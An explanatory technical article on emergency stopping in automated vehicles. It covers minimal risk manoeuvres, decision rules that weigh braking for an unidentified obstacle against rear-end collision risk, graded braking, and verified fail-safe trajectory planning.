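# Emergency stops as the default safe action of autonomous systems, and what they cost when stopping is itself dangerous

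## What a default safe action is, and why it is usually a stop

The default safe action of an autonomous system is what it does when it has no better reliable option. For cars, delivery robots, trains and factory machines, this usually means stopping. Designers favour stopping because a stationary machine does little damage by itself, and people who arrive later can sort out what went wrong. But another vehicle may run into the stopped machine, or the machine may block someone who urgently needs to get past.

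A driverless car is travelling on a motorway at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second, when its sensors detect something low and dark in the lane 100 metres ahead. The software cannot tell whether it is a strip of tyre, a cardboard box, an empty bag or a person lying down. Braking at 8 m/s², roughly what a good car manages on dry asphalt, the car needs $v^2/2a$, about 69 metres, and a little over four seconds to stop, so it must start braking within about a second to stop in time. It has to stop if the object is a person, but stopping for a bag would leave it needlessly stationary in a live lane with a lorry coming up behind.

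### The terms

The car here makes an emergency stop, which means bringing a machine to rest as fast as its design allows, on a person's command or its own (factory machinery has its own categories of stop). Two older engineering terms, fail-safe and fail-operational, describe the design philosophy behind it. In a fail-safe system, a failure leads to a harmless state, usually because the system stops operating. For example, a lift's brakes clamp shut when the power goes out. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced capability, like an airliner that flies on after losing an engine.

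Engineers use "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) tried to define them precisely by assigning a number $o(f)$ to each combination of faults $f$. It equals 1 if the system is still safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A system is fail-safe when $o(f)=0$. When $o(f)=1$, it is "fail-operational" at full performance and "fail-degraded" at reduced performance. One of their examples is a steering system with two electric motors. If one motor fails and goes limp, that motor has failed safe, but the car still steers. It steers at full performance if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and at reduced performance if it cannot. Stopping one component can therefore keep the larger system running.

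Fallback is what an automated system does when it cannot or should not continue its task, and it does not always end in a stop. In one example from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a system that drives in motorway traffic jams meets a crash scene it cannot handle. It asks the person in the driving seat to take over, and that person steers around the crash. If there is no such person, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which takes it from normal operation to a minimal risk condition. This condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot go on, though the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous.

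BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, shows how much the manoeuvre can vary. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might simply halt where it is. In January 2020 BSI defined the condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June the definition had become a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. This change added the stop and weakened the requirement from minimising risk to reducing it. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), from an EU-funded vocabulary, also describes a stopped state that reduces the risk. New UN rules on automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition", which fits the weaker requirement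 better. The United Nations (2026) sent the rules to governments on 30 July 2026, and they count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

The operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. At dusk it has left its domain, even if nothing on it is broken. Remote assistance is advice or confirmation that a distant human gives to a vehicle that still drives itself. In SAE International's example, which is close to the motorway case, a driverless vehicle stops because it detects an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

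### Two reasons to stop

A car on a motorway might brake because something may be lying in the road, or because the car itself has a fault, such as a dead radar, a software crash, a failing power supply or an unreliable estimate of its position. A lorry driver behind cannot tell the difference, but SAE International classifies the two cases differently. It counts responding to an object, however urgently, as normal operation. Fallback begins only when a system fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed to operate in.

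The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes the same separation. It covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. It requires the car to avoid every collision with an obstacle on its path and, under a separate heading, to go directly to a minimal risk condition after recognised damage or misuse. The car may carry on if a momentary position error only makes it appear to have left its domain.

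The separation matters because the engineer is uncertain about different things in each case. With a possible obstacle, the engineer can assume the car works and has to estimate how likely the object is to be solid or alive, what hitting it would do, and what braking would do to anyone following. The errors to count are missed obstacles and false activations, in which the car brakes for something that poses no danger. With a fault, the engineer has to find out which parts still work, how long the backup power will last, and how far the car can get on what is left. The errors here are undetected faults and stops for faults that did not matter. The time available also differs. The car has to respond to an obstacle before reaching it, but a minor fault often leaves time to choose where to stop, as with BSI's car on its way to the hard shoulder.

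Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues (2018), in *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, distinguish functional safety, which concerns the effects of faults, from behavioural safety, which concerns what a fault-free vehicle does. Analysing one well does not make up for neglecting the other. They had analysed an unmanned vehicle that follows a road crew along the hard shoulder to protect it. Even in scenarios with no failure, they found cases where the workers' responsibilities were unclear, so somebody could have activated unmanned driving in a situation that forbade it. An analysis of component failures alone would have left that hazard in place, even with high-quality software and fail-safe hardware.

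This distinction is less clear in practice. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including "objects on the roadway" along with hardware faults, flash ice and lost radio contact. This departs from SAE International's classification, but a car that stops correctly for an object and cannot get past it needs a fallback like any other stuck car. A faulty sensor can also produce the same signal as a real object, so the software may not be able to tell a fault from an obstacle.

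### The case for stopping

The strongest argument for stopping is physical. A moving car has kinetic energy $E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, which is about 1.1 megajoules for two tonnes at 120 km/h. Because energy depends on the square of speed, even a stop that comes too late can make a collision much less severe. Under constant braking, the car in the example slows to 60 km/h after 52 metres and loses three quarters of its energy. If the dark shape turns out to be a person 52 metres away, the car still hits them, but far less violently than at full speed.

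Stopping also requires little capability, which matters because the machine may already have lost some. To swerve, a car has to detect that the next lane is free and predict that it will stay free. To reach the shoulder, it has to detect that there is one. To brake in its own lane, it needs little more than working brakes and enough steering to hold its path. SAE International accordingly describes a last resort beyond the fallback, a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle comes to a controlled stop in its path after an event so severe that the driving system can no longer steer or brake. Designers can also have the stop planned in advance. Stolte and colleagues describe a German research vehicle whose ordinary driving software plans an emergency path and a maximum speed profile alongside its normal route, and passes both to a separate emergency stop system called Safe Halt.

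Stopping is also easier to test than most alternatives. In the European Commission's tests for valet parking, testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the centre of a parking space. The car must stop before the object and go on once the testers remove it, and anyone watching can see whether it did. For an object beside the path, the Commission asks that the car "proportionately react" and adapt its speed, so somebody has to judge what was proportionate. Most alternatives to stopping require this kind of judgement, because a rule such as "carry on carefully" has no obvious pass mark.

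Finally, a stop gives the remote assistant time to connect, look and recognise the bag. At 120 km/h, the car would travel another 33 metres for every second this took. A mistaken stop is also often easy to correct, whereas a mistaken decision to drive on may not be. None of these advantages depends on knowing what the object is, so a stop suits a system that hasn't identified it.

### What the argument takes for granted

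These advantages all concern the machine itself. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that they rest on the assumption that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary or slow-moving vehicle. The energy argument relies on this assumption when another vehicle is following. Braking reduces the car's energy relative to the road, and so relative to a person lying on it. But relative to a lorry following at the same speed, the car had almost no energy before it braked, and every km/h it loses adds to the speed at which the lorry would hit it. Whether a stop lowers the total risk depends on what is ahead of the car and what is behind it, and a stop that needs little perception takes little account of either.

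The assumption that stopping is safe is usually sound in a parking garage at 30 km/h or less, but it may be badly wrong on a motorway at night. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count a manoeuvre as a "minimal risk manoeuvre" if it is made without any analysis of the environment, since it would reach a low-risk state only by luck. Kröger and Brettin note that the stopped state carries the least risk available in the situation, but that this risk may still be unacceptably high. Stolte and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether a stopped state is safe by looking at the vehicle alone, because other road users may have to adapt to it.

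### Braking, standing still, moving off

The risk of a stop falls into three periods, and for small probabilities they roughly add up:

$$R_{\text{stop}} \approx R_{\text{brake}} + r_{\text{stand}}\,T + R_{\text{move}}$$

Here $r_{\text{stand}}$ is the risk per minute of standing in a given place and $T$ is the number of minutes the vehicle stands there. Stopping is better if the sum is smaller than the risk of the best alternative, such as continuing slowly.

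Braking lasts seconds, and the danger is mostly of being hit from behind, though passengers may also be thrown forward. Standing still may last anywhere from a minute to several hours, and the risk includes both collisions with the stationary vehicle and the harm it causes by blocking the way. Because this risk grows with the stopped time $T$, a stop that is harmless for thirty seconds can become the main hazard on the road if nobody comes. Kröger and Brettin cite an earlier proposal to judge stopped states by how often vehicles enter them, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

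Designers have thought least about how a vehicle moves off again after a stop. Under the EU rules that Kröger and Brettin review, a fully automated vehicle may leave its stopped state only after its self-checks, a person on board or at a distance, or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. A 2024 ISO standard is stricter and always requires human interaction. For valet parking, the European Commission lets the car leave once a driver has switched it to manual and drives it away. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specification, in the rules or the mandatory standards, of how a vehicle should return to traffic, and nothing on what to do with one that has only partly recovered, such as a vehicle that has lost its backup power supply but still drives. The remote operator has to understand the scene through the vehicle's sensors, possibly after hours of having nothing to do and while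 looking after several other vehicles. Kröger and Brettin consider errors here "rather likely", though they expect fewer with experience. They base this judgement on an analysis of the task and give no error counts.

No single kind of evidence covers the three periods evenly. Calculations and proofs work best for braking, where distances and decelerations are known or can be bounded, and they usually end when the vehicle stops. Track tests cover the same period with real hardware. The valet parking test also covers restarting, but only in a simple scene with the obstacle gone. Crash records can include collisions from any of the periods, but they miss delays without a collision, such as an ambulance held up for four minutes behind a stationary car.

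Incident reports include some events that crash records miss. Tandon and colleagues compiled a table of eleven incidents. Going by its descriptions, six involve vehicles standing in someone's way, one involves abrupt stops, and two involve cars that moved off while police were dealing with them. Stationary vehicles may make up so much of the list partly because a blocked fire crew is more likely to complain than a driver who braked in time behind a robotaxi. The list also lacks a denominator, because it doesn't count the stops that went well. Mandatory reporting could supply one, but the UN rules may leave out some unsafe stops. In an April 2026 comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out that the draft required no report when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occurred while it stood there.

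Design standards and laws record what engineers and regulators expected of each period, but they cannot show how often anything happens. They contain little about moving off, which is itself informative. Trains, reactors and software agents provide longer or quite different experience of all three periods, including the restart, but it is debatable whether their surroundings resemble a road.

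## Deciding whether to brake for an unexpected obstacle

A car with working sensors and brakes can respond to an object it cannot identify by braking hard, braking gently, steering round it, driving over it or carrying on as before. Each response requires different knowledge, and most are possible only if the car begins them far enough from the object. The table gives these minimum distances for a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a dry road. The accelerations are illustrative, and the distances exclude sensor and brake delays.

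| Response | What the system has to know | Last distance at which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Brake gently, at 3 m/s² | That the object might matter | 104 m |
| Brake hard, at 8 m/s² | How much grip the road offers, and what is following | 39 m |
| Steer 2 m to one side, at 5 m/s² | Where the object ends, and that the space beside it is free and will stay free | 22 m |
| Drive over it | Its height and hardness, and that it is not alive | Depends on when the sensors can measure its height |
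| Carry on | That it is harmless, or that every other response is worse | None |

The braking distances come from $v^2/2a$. A car that accelerates sideways at $a_y$ takes $\sqrt{2y/a_y}$ seconds to move over by $y$ metres. Here that is 0.9 seconds, in which the car travels 22 metres along the road. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while steering distance grows only in proportion to speed. With these values the two are equal at about 52 km/h. Above that speed, a car can still steer round an object when it is too late to stop.

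Driving over the object makes sense for a flat piece of cardboard, but an object's height is hard to measure in time. Something 10 cm high at a distance of 100 metres fills only about 0.06 degrees of a sensor's view. Braking also tips the car's nose down, which reduces its clearance over the object.

### Braking or steering

Simulations also show that steering can prevent a collision when braking alone cannot. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a computer model of a human driver following another car. At 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds, the simulated driver typically just braked when the car ahead slowed. With shorter gaps and higher speeds, braking alone could not prevent a collision, and the simulated driver braked and swerved.

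*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of a car facing a collision at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, the time left and the road's grip. Evasive steering avoided 81% of the collisions. It also cut the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone.

This is a large benefit, but Arab and colleagues assume that the car's perception system can tell whether a hazard is present. A car that has seen only a dark shape can't tell, and if it swerves for an empty bag, it needlessly puts people in the next lane at risk. Their result therefore supports steering round an obstacle that the car has identified, with free space beside it, but gives much less support for steering round an unknown object.

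### What waiting costs

Evidence usually improves as the car gets closer, but waiting for it leaves less room to stop. At 25 m/s, the car travels 12.5 metres in half a second. Suppose it first detects the object 45 metres ahead. If it brakes at 8 m/s² immediately, it stops 6 metres short. If it waits half a second before braking, it has 32.5 metres left and hits the object at $\sqrt{25^2 - 2\cdot 8\cdot 32.5}$, or about 10 m/s.

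With more distance, the car can delay braking and still stop in time. If it detects the object at 100 metres while travelling at 90 km/h, and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it can watch the object for a little over two seconds before braking. At 120 km/h, as in the earlier motorway example, it can watch for only about 0.7 seconds, roughly a third as long.

How much evidence a system requires before braking also determines which mistakes it makes. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup system that checks the car's planned path with its own lidar ten times a second. It uses two standard measures of urgency. The time-to-brake is how long the car can delay full braking and still avoid a collision, and the brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the available deceleration.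 The system normally brakes only when an object meets its criteria in two or three consecutive scans, so that one noisy measurement doesn't stop the car.

Pan and colleagues tested the rule in 200,000 simulated encounters with a small target crossing the path of a car driving at 3 to 30 km/h. The system braked in only 1.12% of the encounters that would have ended without a collision, but it did not brake in 24.2% of the collisions that immediate braking could have prevented. When it braked, it did so an average of 0.35 seconds before the impact would have happened. It performed far better when a vehicle ahead braked, missing 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, but in those tests the simulation provided a stable track of the vehicle from the first scan. Pan and colleagues accept the missed crossings because they expect the main driving system to handle anything that stays visible for several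 scans.

### The decision rule

Whether to accept more false alarms or more missed obstacles depends on the harm that each does. Hard braking is justified when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it can be expected to cause:

$$p\,H_{\text{front}} > q\,H_{\text{rear}} + D$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a harmful collision ahead that braking would prevent, and $q$ is the probability that braking causes a vehicle behind to hit the car. $H_{\text{front}}$ and $H_{\text{rear}}$ are the harms of those two collisions. $D$ is the disruption that a hard stop causes even without a collision, such as a jolt to the passengers or a blocked lane.

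Dividing by $H_{\text{front}}$ gives the lowest value of $p$ at which the car should brake hard. Take $H_{\text{front}}=100$, $q=0.02$, $H_{\text{rear}}=20$ and $D=0.1$. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{0.02\times 20 + 0.1}{100} = 0.005$$

so the car should brake for an object even if there is only a 1 in 200 chance that doing so prevents a serious collision. These numbers are only illustrative, but the threshold will be low whenever the object could be a person and the road behind is fairly clear.

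The probability $p$ is high only if the object is real, dangerous to hit, and in the way when the car arrives, and the car has room to stop. It can therefore differ greatly from the confidence that an object detector reports. A detector may be 95% sure that something is there, but $p$ is tiny if the thing is almost certainly a bag. Pan and colleagues' system checks whether a crossing object will be in the way by predicting whether it will have left the path in time. If the car is already too close to stop, the left side of the rule should count how much braking reduces the harm of the impact.

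The software should also weigh everything the object might be, not only what it most likely is. Suppose it gives a 0.3% chance that the object is a person, with a harm of 100, and a 10% chance that it is a heavy piece of tyre, with a harm of 3. Otherwise the object is a bag. The person and the tyre each add 0.3 to the expected harm of not braking. Neither alone reaches the 0.5 expected harm of braking, but together they add 0.6, so the car should brake even though the object is probably a bag.

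A well-tuned braking rule may therefore produce mostly false alarms. If one in every thousand objects entering the car's path would lead to an avoidable collision, the error rates from Pan and colleagues' crossing simulation imply that only about 6% of brake commands would be for real dangers. That is still twelve times the threshold of 0.5%, so braking would be right under these values.

If a lorry close behind raises $q$ to 0.3 and $H_{\text{rear}}$ to 60, the threshold rises from 0.005 to 0.181. With nothing behind the car, $q$ is zero and the threshold falls to 0.001. An object with $p=0.05$ would justify hard braking in the original example or with nothing behind the car, but not with the lorry there.

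This doesn't mean that the car should ignore a 1 in 20 chance of hitting someone, because it can also brake gently. Writing $h$ for hard and $g$ for gentle braking, the harder option is better if

$$(p_h-p_g)\,H_{\text{front}} > (q_h-q_g)\,H_{\text{rear}} + (D_h-D_g)$$

If the object is far enough away for gentle braking to stop the car in time, $p_h$ and $p_g$ are equal and the left side is zero. Hard braking then only adds to the risk of being hit from behind.

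### The car behind

How hard a car can brake without being hit from behind depends on the gap to the following vehicle, its driver's reaction time and its brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 37.5 metres (1.5 seconds) apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 39.1 metres. The follower uses up a distance equal to the whole gap before its driver touches the brakes. It then has 39.1 metres in which to stop but needs 52.1, so it hits the front car at

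$$\sqrt{25^2 - 2\cdot 6\cdot 39.1} \approx 12.5\ \text{m/s}$$

or 45 km/h. If the front car brakes at 5 m/s² instead, it takes 62.5 metres to stop, and the follower comes to rest about 10 metres short of it.

The limit between these outcomes follows from comparing where the two cars stop. With a gap $g$, a reaction time $\tau$, and decelerations $a_1$ for the front car and $a_2$ for the follower, there is no collision if

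$$g + \frac{v^2}{2a_1} \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a_2}$$

In the example, $g$ equals $v\tau$, so these terms cancel, leaving $a_1 \le a_2$. The front car can brake at up to 6 m/s², as hard as the follower. This comparison is valid when the vehicles are closest at the end of the stop, as they are in all the cases here.

The limit depends strongly on the gap between the cars. At 50 metres, the front car can brake at up to 7.9 m/s², which is almost full braking. At 25 metres, it can brake at only 4.8 m/s², or 3.8 m/s² if the vehicle behind is a lorry that brakes at 4.5 m/s².

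At 3.8 m/s² the car needs 82 metres to stop, so it can stop for an object further away than that without being hit by the lorry. If the object is closer than 39 metres, the car cannot stop for it at all. Between 39 and 82 metres, the car can avoid the object only by braking harder than the lorry can. If the car braked fully, the lorry would hit it with a speed difference of about 16 m/s. In this range, the decision rule has to weigh one collision against the other.

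The calculation covers only the first follower, but the danger can be greater further back. As *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains, each driver in a line reacts later than the one in front, and the delays add up. A car further back may therefore crash even if the first follower stops in time. If $q$ includes only collisions with the braking car, it leaves out these crashes, even though the braking caused them.

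### Braking gently first

The limit of 6 m/s² suggests that a car should brake no harder than the distance ahead requires. The car can also brake gently while still identifying the object and then harder if the object turns out to be dangerous, which engineers call graded braking.

Suppose the car in the two-car example needs 1.5 seconds to identify the object. If it waits without braking and then brakes at 8 m/s², it travels 76.6 metres in all, and the follower still hits it at 12.5 m/s. If it brakes at 3 m/s² while identifying the object and at 8 m/s² afterwards, it travels 60.4 metres. A follower who responds to the first brake lights by braking at 6 m/s² stops about 8 metres short of the car. If the object turns out to be a bag, the car can release the brakes, having slowed by 4.5 m/s.

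This result depends on how the driver behind interprets the brake lights. A driver who sees a car slowing gently may also slow gently. If the car behind first brakes at 3 m/s² and its driver takes another 1.5 seconds to react to the harder braking, it hits the front car at about 10 m/s. Graded braking then does very little to reduce the impact, though it still shortens the stop by 16 metres compared with waiting.

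*Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) simulates staged braking by a car travelling at 25 m/s towards a slower vehicle that suddenly brakes. The car first brakes at 4 m/s², then at 7 m/s² when the gap falls to a calculated minimum, and stops 4.1 metres behind the other vehicle. Because the thresholds depend on the gap ahead, the algorithm doesn't have to detect a following vehicle for the gentler first stage to help it. That first stage already counts as emergency braking under UN Regulation No 131, which sets the boundary at a deceleration demand of 4 m/s², according to *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021).

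The best evidence for gentler braking is based on the gaps that real drivers left between vehicles. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight urban road. In each scene they simulated the front vehicle stopping suddenly, as if its remote driver had lost the radio connection, and checked whether the vehicle behind hit it. They used two models of the following driver, one that brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after a delay and one that adjusts its braking to the gap.

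| Follower's reaction time | Collisions when the front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |

The ranges reflect the difference between the two driver models. At a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, halving the deceleration removed at least three quarters of the collisions. Brettin and colleagues stress that these figures are shares of starting scenes, not crash rates. Many scenes show the same pair of vehicles moments apart, and the simulation does not account for how often a connection fails. It also leaves out anything in front of the braking vehicle, so it cannot show how many people or cars the vehicle would hit by taking longer to stop.

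When a car stops because it has lost its connection, the driver behind cannot see a reason to expect the stop. The same is often true when a car brakes for a small object on the road, because the car hides the object from the driver behind. It is less true when the obstacle is a pedestrian whom both drivers can see.

### Methods that include the traffic behind

A braking system can account for traffic behind the car by predicting the outcome of several decelerations and choosing the one with the lowest expected harm. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, built such a system for a car whose electronics fail completely. While the electronics still work, a planner predicts where other vehicles will be along the path the car would follow after a failure. It adds up the penalties for possible collisions and bad stopping places, and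 sets a hydraulic valve to the best braking strength at least four times a second. If the electronics fail, the valve stays where it is and the brakes apply that pressure.

In one simulation, a car is driving along a town street with another close behind, so the planner chooses gentle braking. When the car starts to turn left, gentle braking would take it into the path of oncoming traffic, so the planner switches to full braking. A moment later it finds a deceleration that would carry the car across both oncoming lanes to a safe place. No single braking strength would have suited all three moments. In 70 stops on a closed track, with three valve settings, repeated stops from the same speed ended within 6 metres of one another. This is precise enough to be useful, but that variation would use up much of the 10-metre margin in the two-car example.

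Beyerer and colleagues developed the planner for system failures, but the same calculation could be used for an unidentified object if the planner were also given the probability of hitting it and the harm that would result. They expect full braking to be safest at low speed on dry city streets, and gentler braking to be better on wet roads or on motorways with close traffic behind. Brettin and colleagues' simulations, which produced many collisions on an urban road even at a deceleration of 3.41 m/s², cast doubt on the claim about city streets. The town-street simulation also casts doubt on it, because the planner chose gentle braking when another car followed closely.

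Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error, to control the middle car of three. The algorithm receives a large penalty for a collision and a smaller one as either gap shrinks. Leaving out constants, the smaller penalty is

$$\frac{f_{\text{front}}}{d_{\text{front}}}+\frac{f_{\text{rear}}}{d_{\text{rear}}}$$

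where the $d$ terms are the gaps after subtracting vehicle length and a minimum distance, and the $f$ terms are weights. With a fixed total space, the penalty is lowest when $d_{\text{front}}/d_{\text{rear}}=\sqrt{f_{\text{front}}/f_{\text{rear}}}$. (The published solution has this ratio upside down, which makes no difference when the weights are equal.) Giving the front four times the weight of the rear therefore makes the front gap twice as long.

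Chen and colleagues ran 40,000 simulations with different decelerations for the vehicles ahead and behind. Where the middle car had enough room to stop safely, their method avoided a collision in 99% of cases. A simple rule that braked at 7.5 m/s² whenever a collision ahead was less than 1.4 seconds away succeeded in 36.77%. Part of this difference arises because the simple rule brakes late and always at full strength. The vehicles behind also followed programmed braking rules, so the algorithm could learn how they would behave, which it could not do as well with a distracted human driver.

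When a lorry cut in behind the car, the trained algorithm briefly accelerated although the vehicle ahead was braking. Chen and colleagues gave front and rear collisions the same penalty, which may be reasonable when there is a vehicle on each side. If the object ahead is unknown and could be a person, a front collision should carry a much larger penalty, and accelerating towards the object would be hard to justify.

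### When the estimate of the rear risk is wrong

All these methods depend on an estimate of what the driver behind will do. Beyerer and colleagues could not calculate how much safety their system adds because realistic models of other drivers' reactions were unavailable. A rear sensor can measure a lorry's distance and speed, but it can't detect how heavy the load is or whether the driver is looking at the road.

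In Brettin and colleagues' results, when the front vehicle braked at 3.41 m/s², raising the follower's reaction time from one second to two raised the share of collisions from 8–9% to 49–73%. Using these shares as $q$ in the earlier example, with $H_{\text{rear}}$ still at 20, raises the threshold for $p$ from about 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15. A car that overestimates the follower's reaction time by one second could therefore fail to brake hard for an object that has a 5% chance of being a person, while one that underestimates it could brake hard for a bag and be hit from behind.

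One argument for a fixed rule that depends only on what is ahead is that engineers can test it at every speed and distance. Another is that a wrong guess about a lorry driver behind cannot stop the car from braking. Pan and colleagues use a fixed rule, though their stated reasons are that it runs on cheap hardware and supports a safety argument. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving distances, makes the following vehicle responsible for keeping far enough back.

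But a fixed rule still includes an assumption about the risk from behind, usually that it is zero. Pan and colleagues report that no braking intervention caused a collision in their simulations, but they simulated only one other object at a time, so no following vehicle could have hit the braking one. Measured rear-end collision rates could give a better average value for $q$, but an average would still be badly wrong when a loaded lorry is 15 metres behind.

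The case for using an estimate of the danger from behind is strongest when the car has distance to spare. At 25 m/s, a car that detects an object 100 metres ahead can stop in time by braking at 3.1 m/s². If it brakes gently because it has overestimated the danger from behind, the mistake does little harm, because it can brake harder later. At 45 metres it needs 6.9 m/s², and the same mistake could kill someone. A designer could therefore let the car brake more gently for traffic behind when the object is far away, but not let that traffic prevent full braking when the object is close and may be a person.

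## Proofs that a vehicle can always stop in time, and what they assume

Fail-safe trajectory planning works earlier than a braking rule, which responds to an object that has already appeared. It lets the car begin a movement only after checking a way to end that movement safely, usually by stopping. Engineers can then prove that the car will not cause a collision, under assumptions that mostly leave out the driver behind.

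### Keeping a stop in reserve

The planner has to keep the car out of inevitable collision states, in which every trajectory open to the vehicle ends in a collision. A car travelling at 120 km/h needs 69 metres to stop, so it cannot stop for a large object 60 metres ahead in its lane. If the next lane is free, the car is not yet in an inevitable collision state, because it can still move 2 metres sideways within about 30 metres. At 20 metres from the object, it can neither stop nor move aside in time. A planner that only checks whether the next half second is free of collisions could let the car get this close.

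Finding all such states in real traffic takes too much computation, since they depend on everything the car could do over unlimited time. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore compute a smaller set of states from which they can show that the car could avoid a collision by stopping or swerving into the next lane, even if the vehicle ahead brakes fully. The set omits some safe states, so the car sometimes rejects a harmless plan, but it never accepts one that leaves no way to avoid a collision.

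The car repeats the following steps in each planning cycle:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The checking software computes every place that those road users could legally reach, and finds the last moment at which the car could follow the proposal and still have a way out.
3. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all those places and ends in a safe state. It tries braking first, then swerving.
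4. If it finds such a trajectory, the car accepts the new plan with the fail-safe ending attached. Otherwise the car continues with the last plan that passed, including its ending.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If it has a verified plan in one cycle, then in the next it either gets a new one or keeps the old one, so it always has a safe way to finish. If it has begun to stop, it can return to normal driving as soon as a new proposal passes.

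Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* presents an earlier version, which always has an emergency manoeuvre available that ends in a stop. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a design for decision-making software in which every component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory.

These designs are related to an older idea in control engineering, the backup controller. A complex controller drives the machine, and a switch hands control to a simple, trusted controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. One version is called the Simplex architecture. Safety then depends on the switch and the simple controller, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. In a car, the switch has to act before the car enters an inevitable collision state, where even a perfect backup could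 not prevent a crash.

### Driving tests with a deliberately bad planner

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. They also put a foam dummy car in the BMW's lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the dummy. Seven seconds into the run, it switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped directly in front of the dummy.

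In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard while the BMW was travelling at 12.6 m/s. The BMW swerved onto the shoulder, which it could start doing slightly later than braking. It avoided a collision in all 127 experiments, and each check took less than 40 milliseconds. The tests show that a real car can follow these trajectories and compute them fast enough. They are weaker evidence about perception, because the vehicle that cut in existed only in the BMW's software.

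To see how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human along a 17 km route near Munich. They later ran the checks on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the proposed plan. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed.

They judged 47 of these failures to be justified. The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead in 26, the software's estimate of its surroundings was very uncertain in 18, and a pedestrian suddenly entered the road in three. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the software lacked the right-of-way rules and predicted that other vehicles would turn across the car's path. The solver failed in 14, and the remaining seven came from one vehicle driving off the map into a parking area.

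Pek and Althoff conclude that the method is not overly cautious. The longest false intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%, and they expect that passengers would not notice this immediately. But a driver behind would see the car slow from 50 to 35 km/h for no apparent reason. The recordings cannot show how that driver would react, because the interventions were never carried out.

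### The distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formula for a safe following distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum distance is

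$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, while the front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

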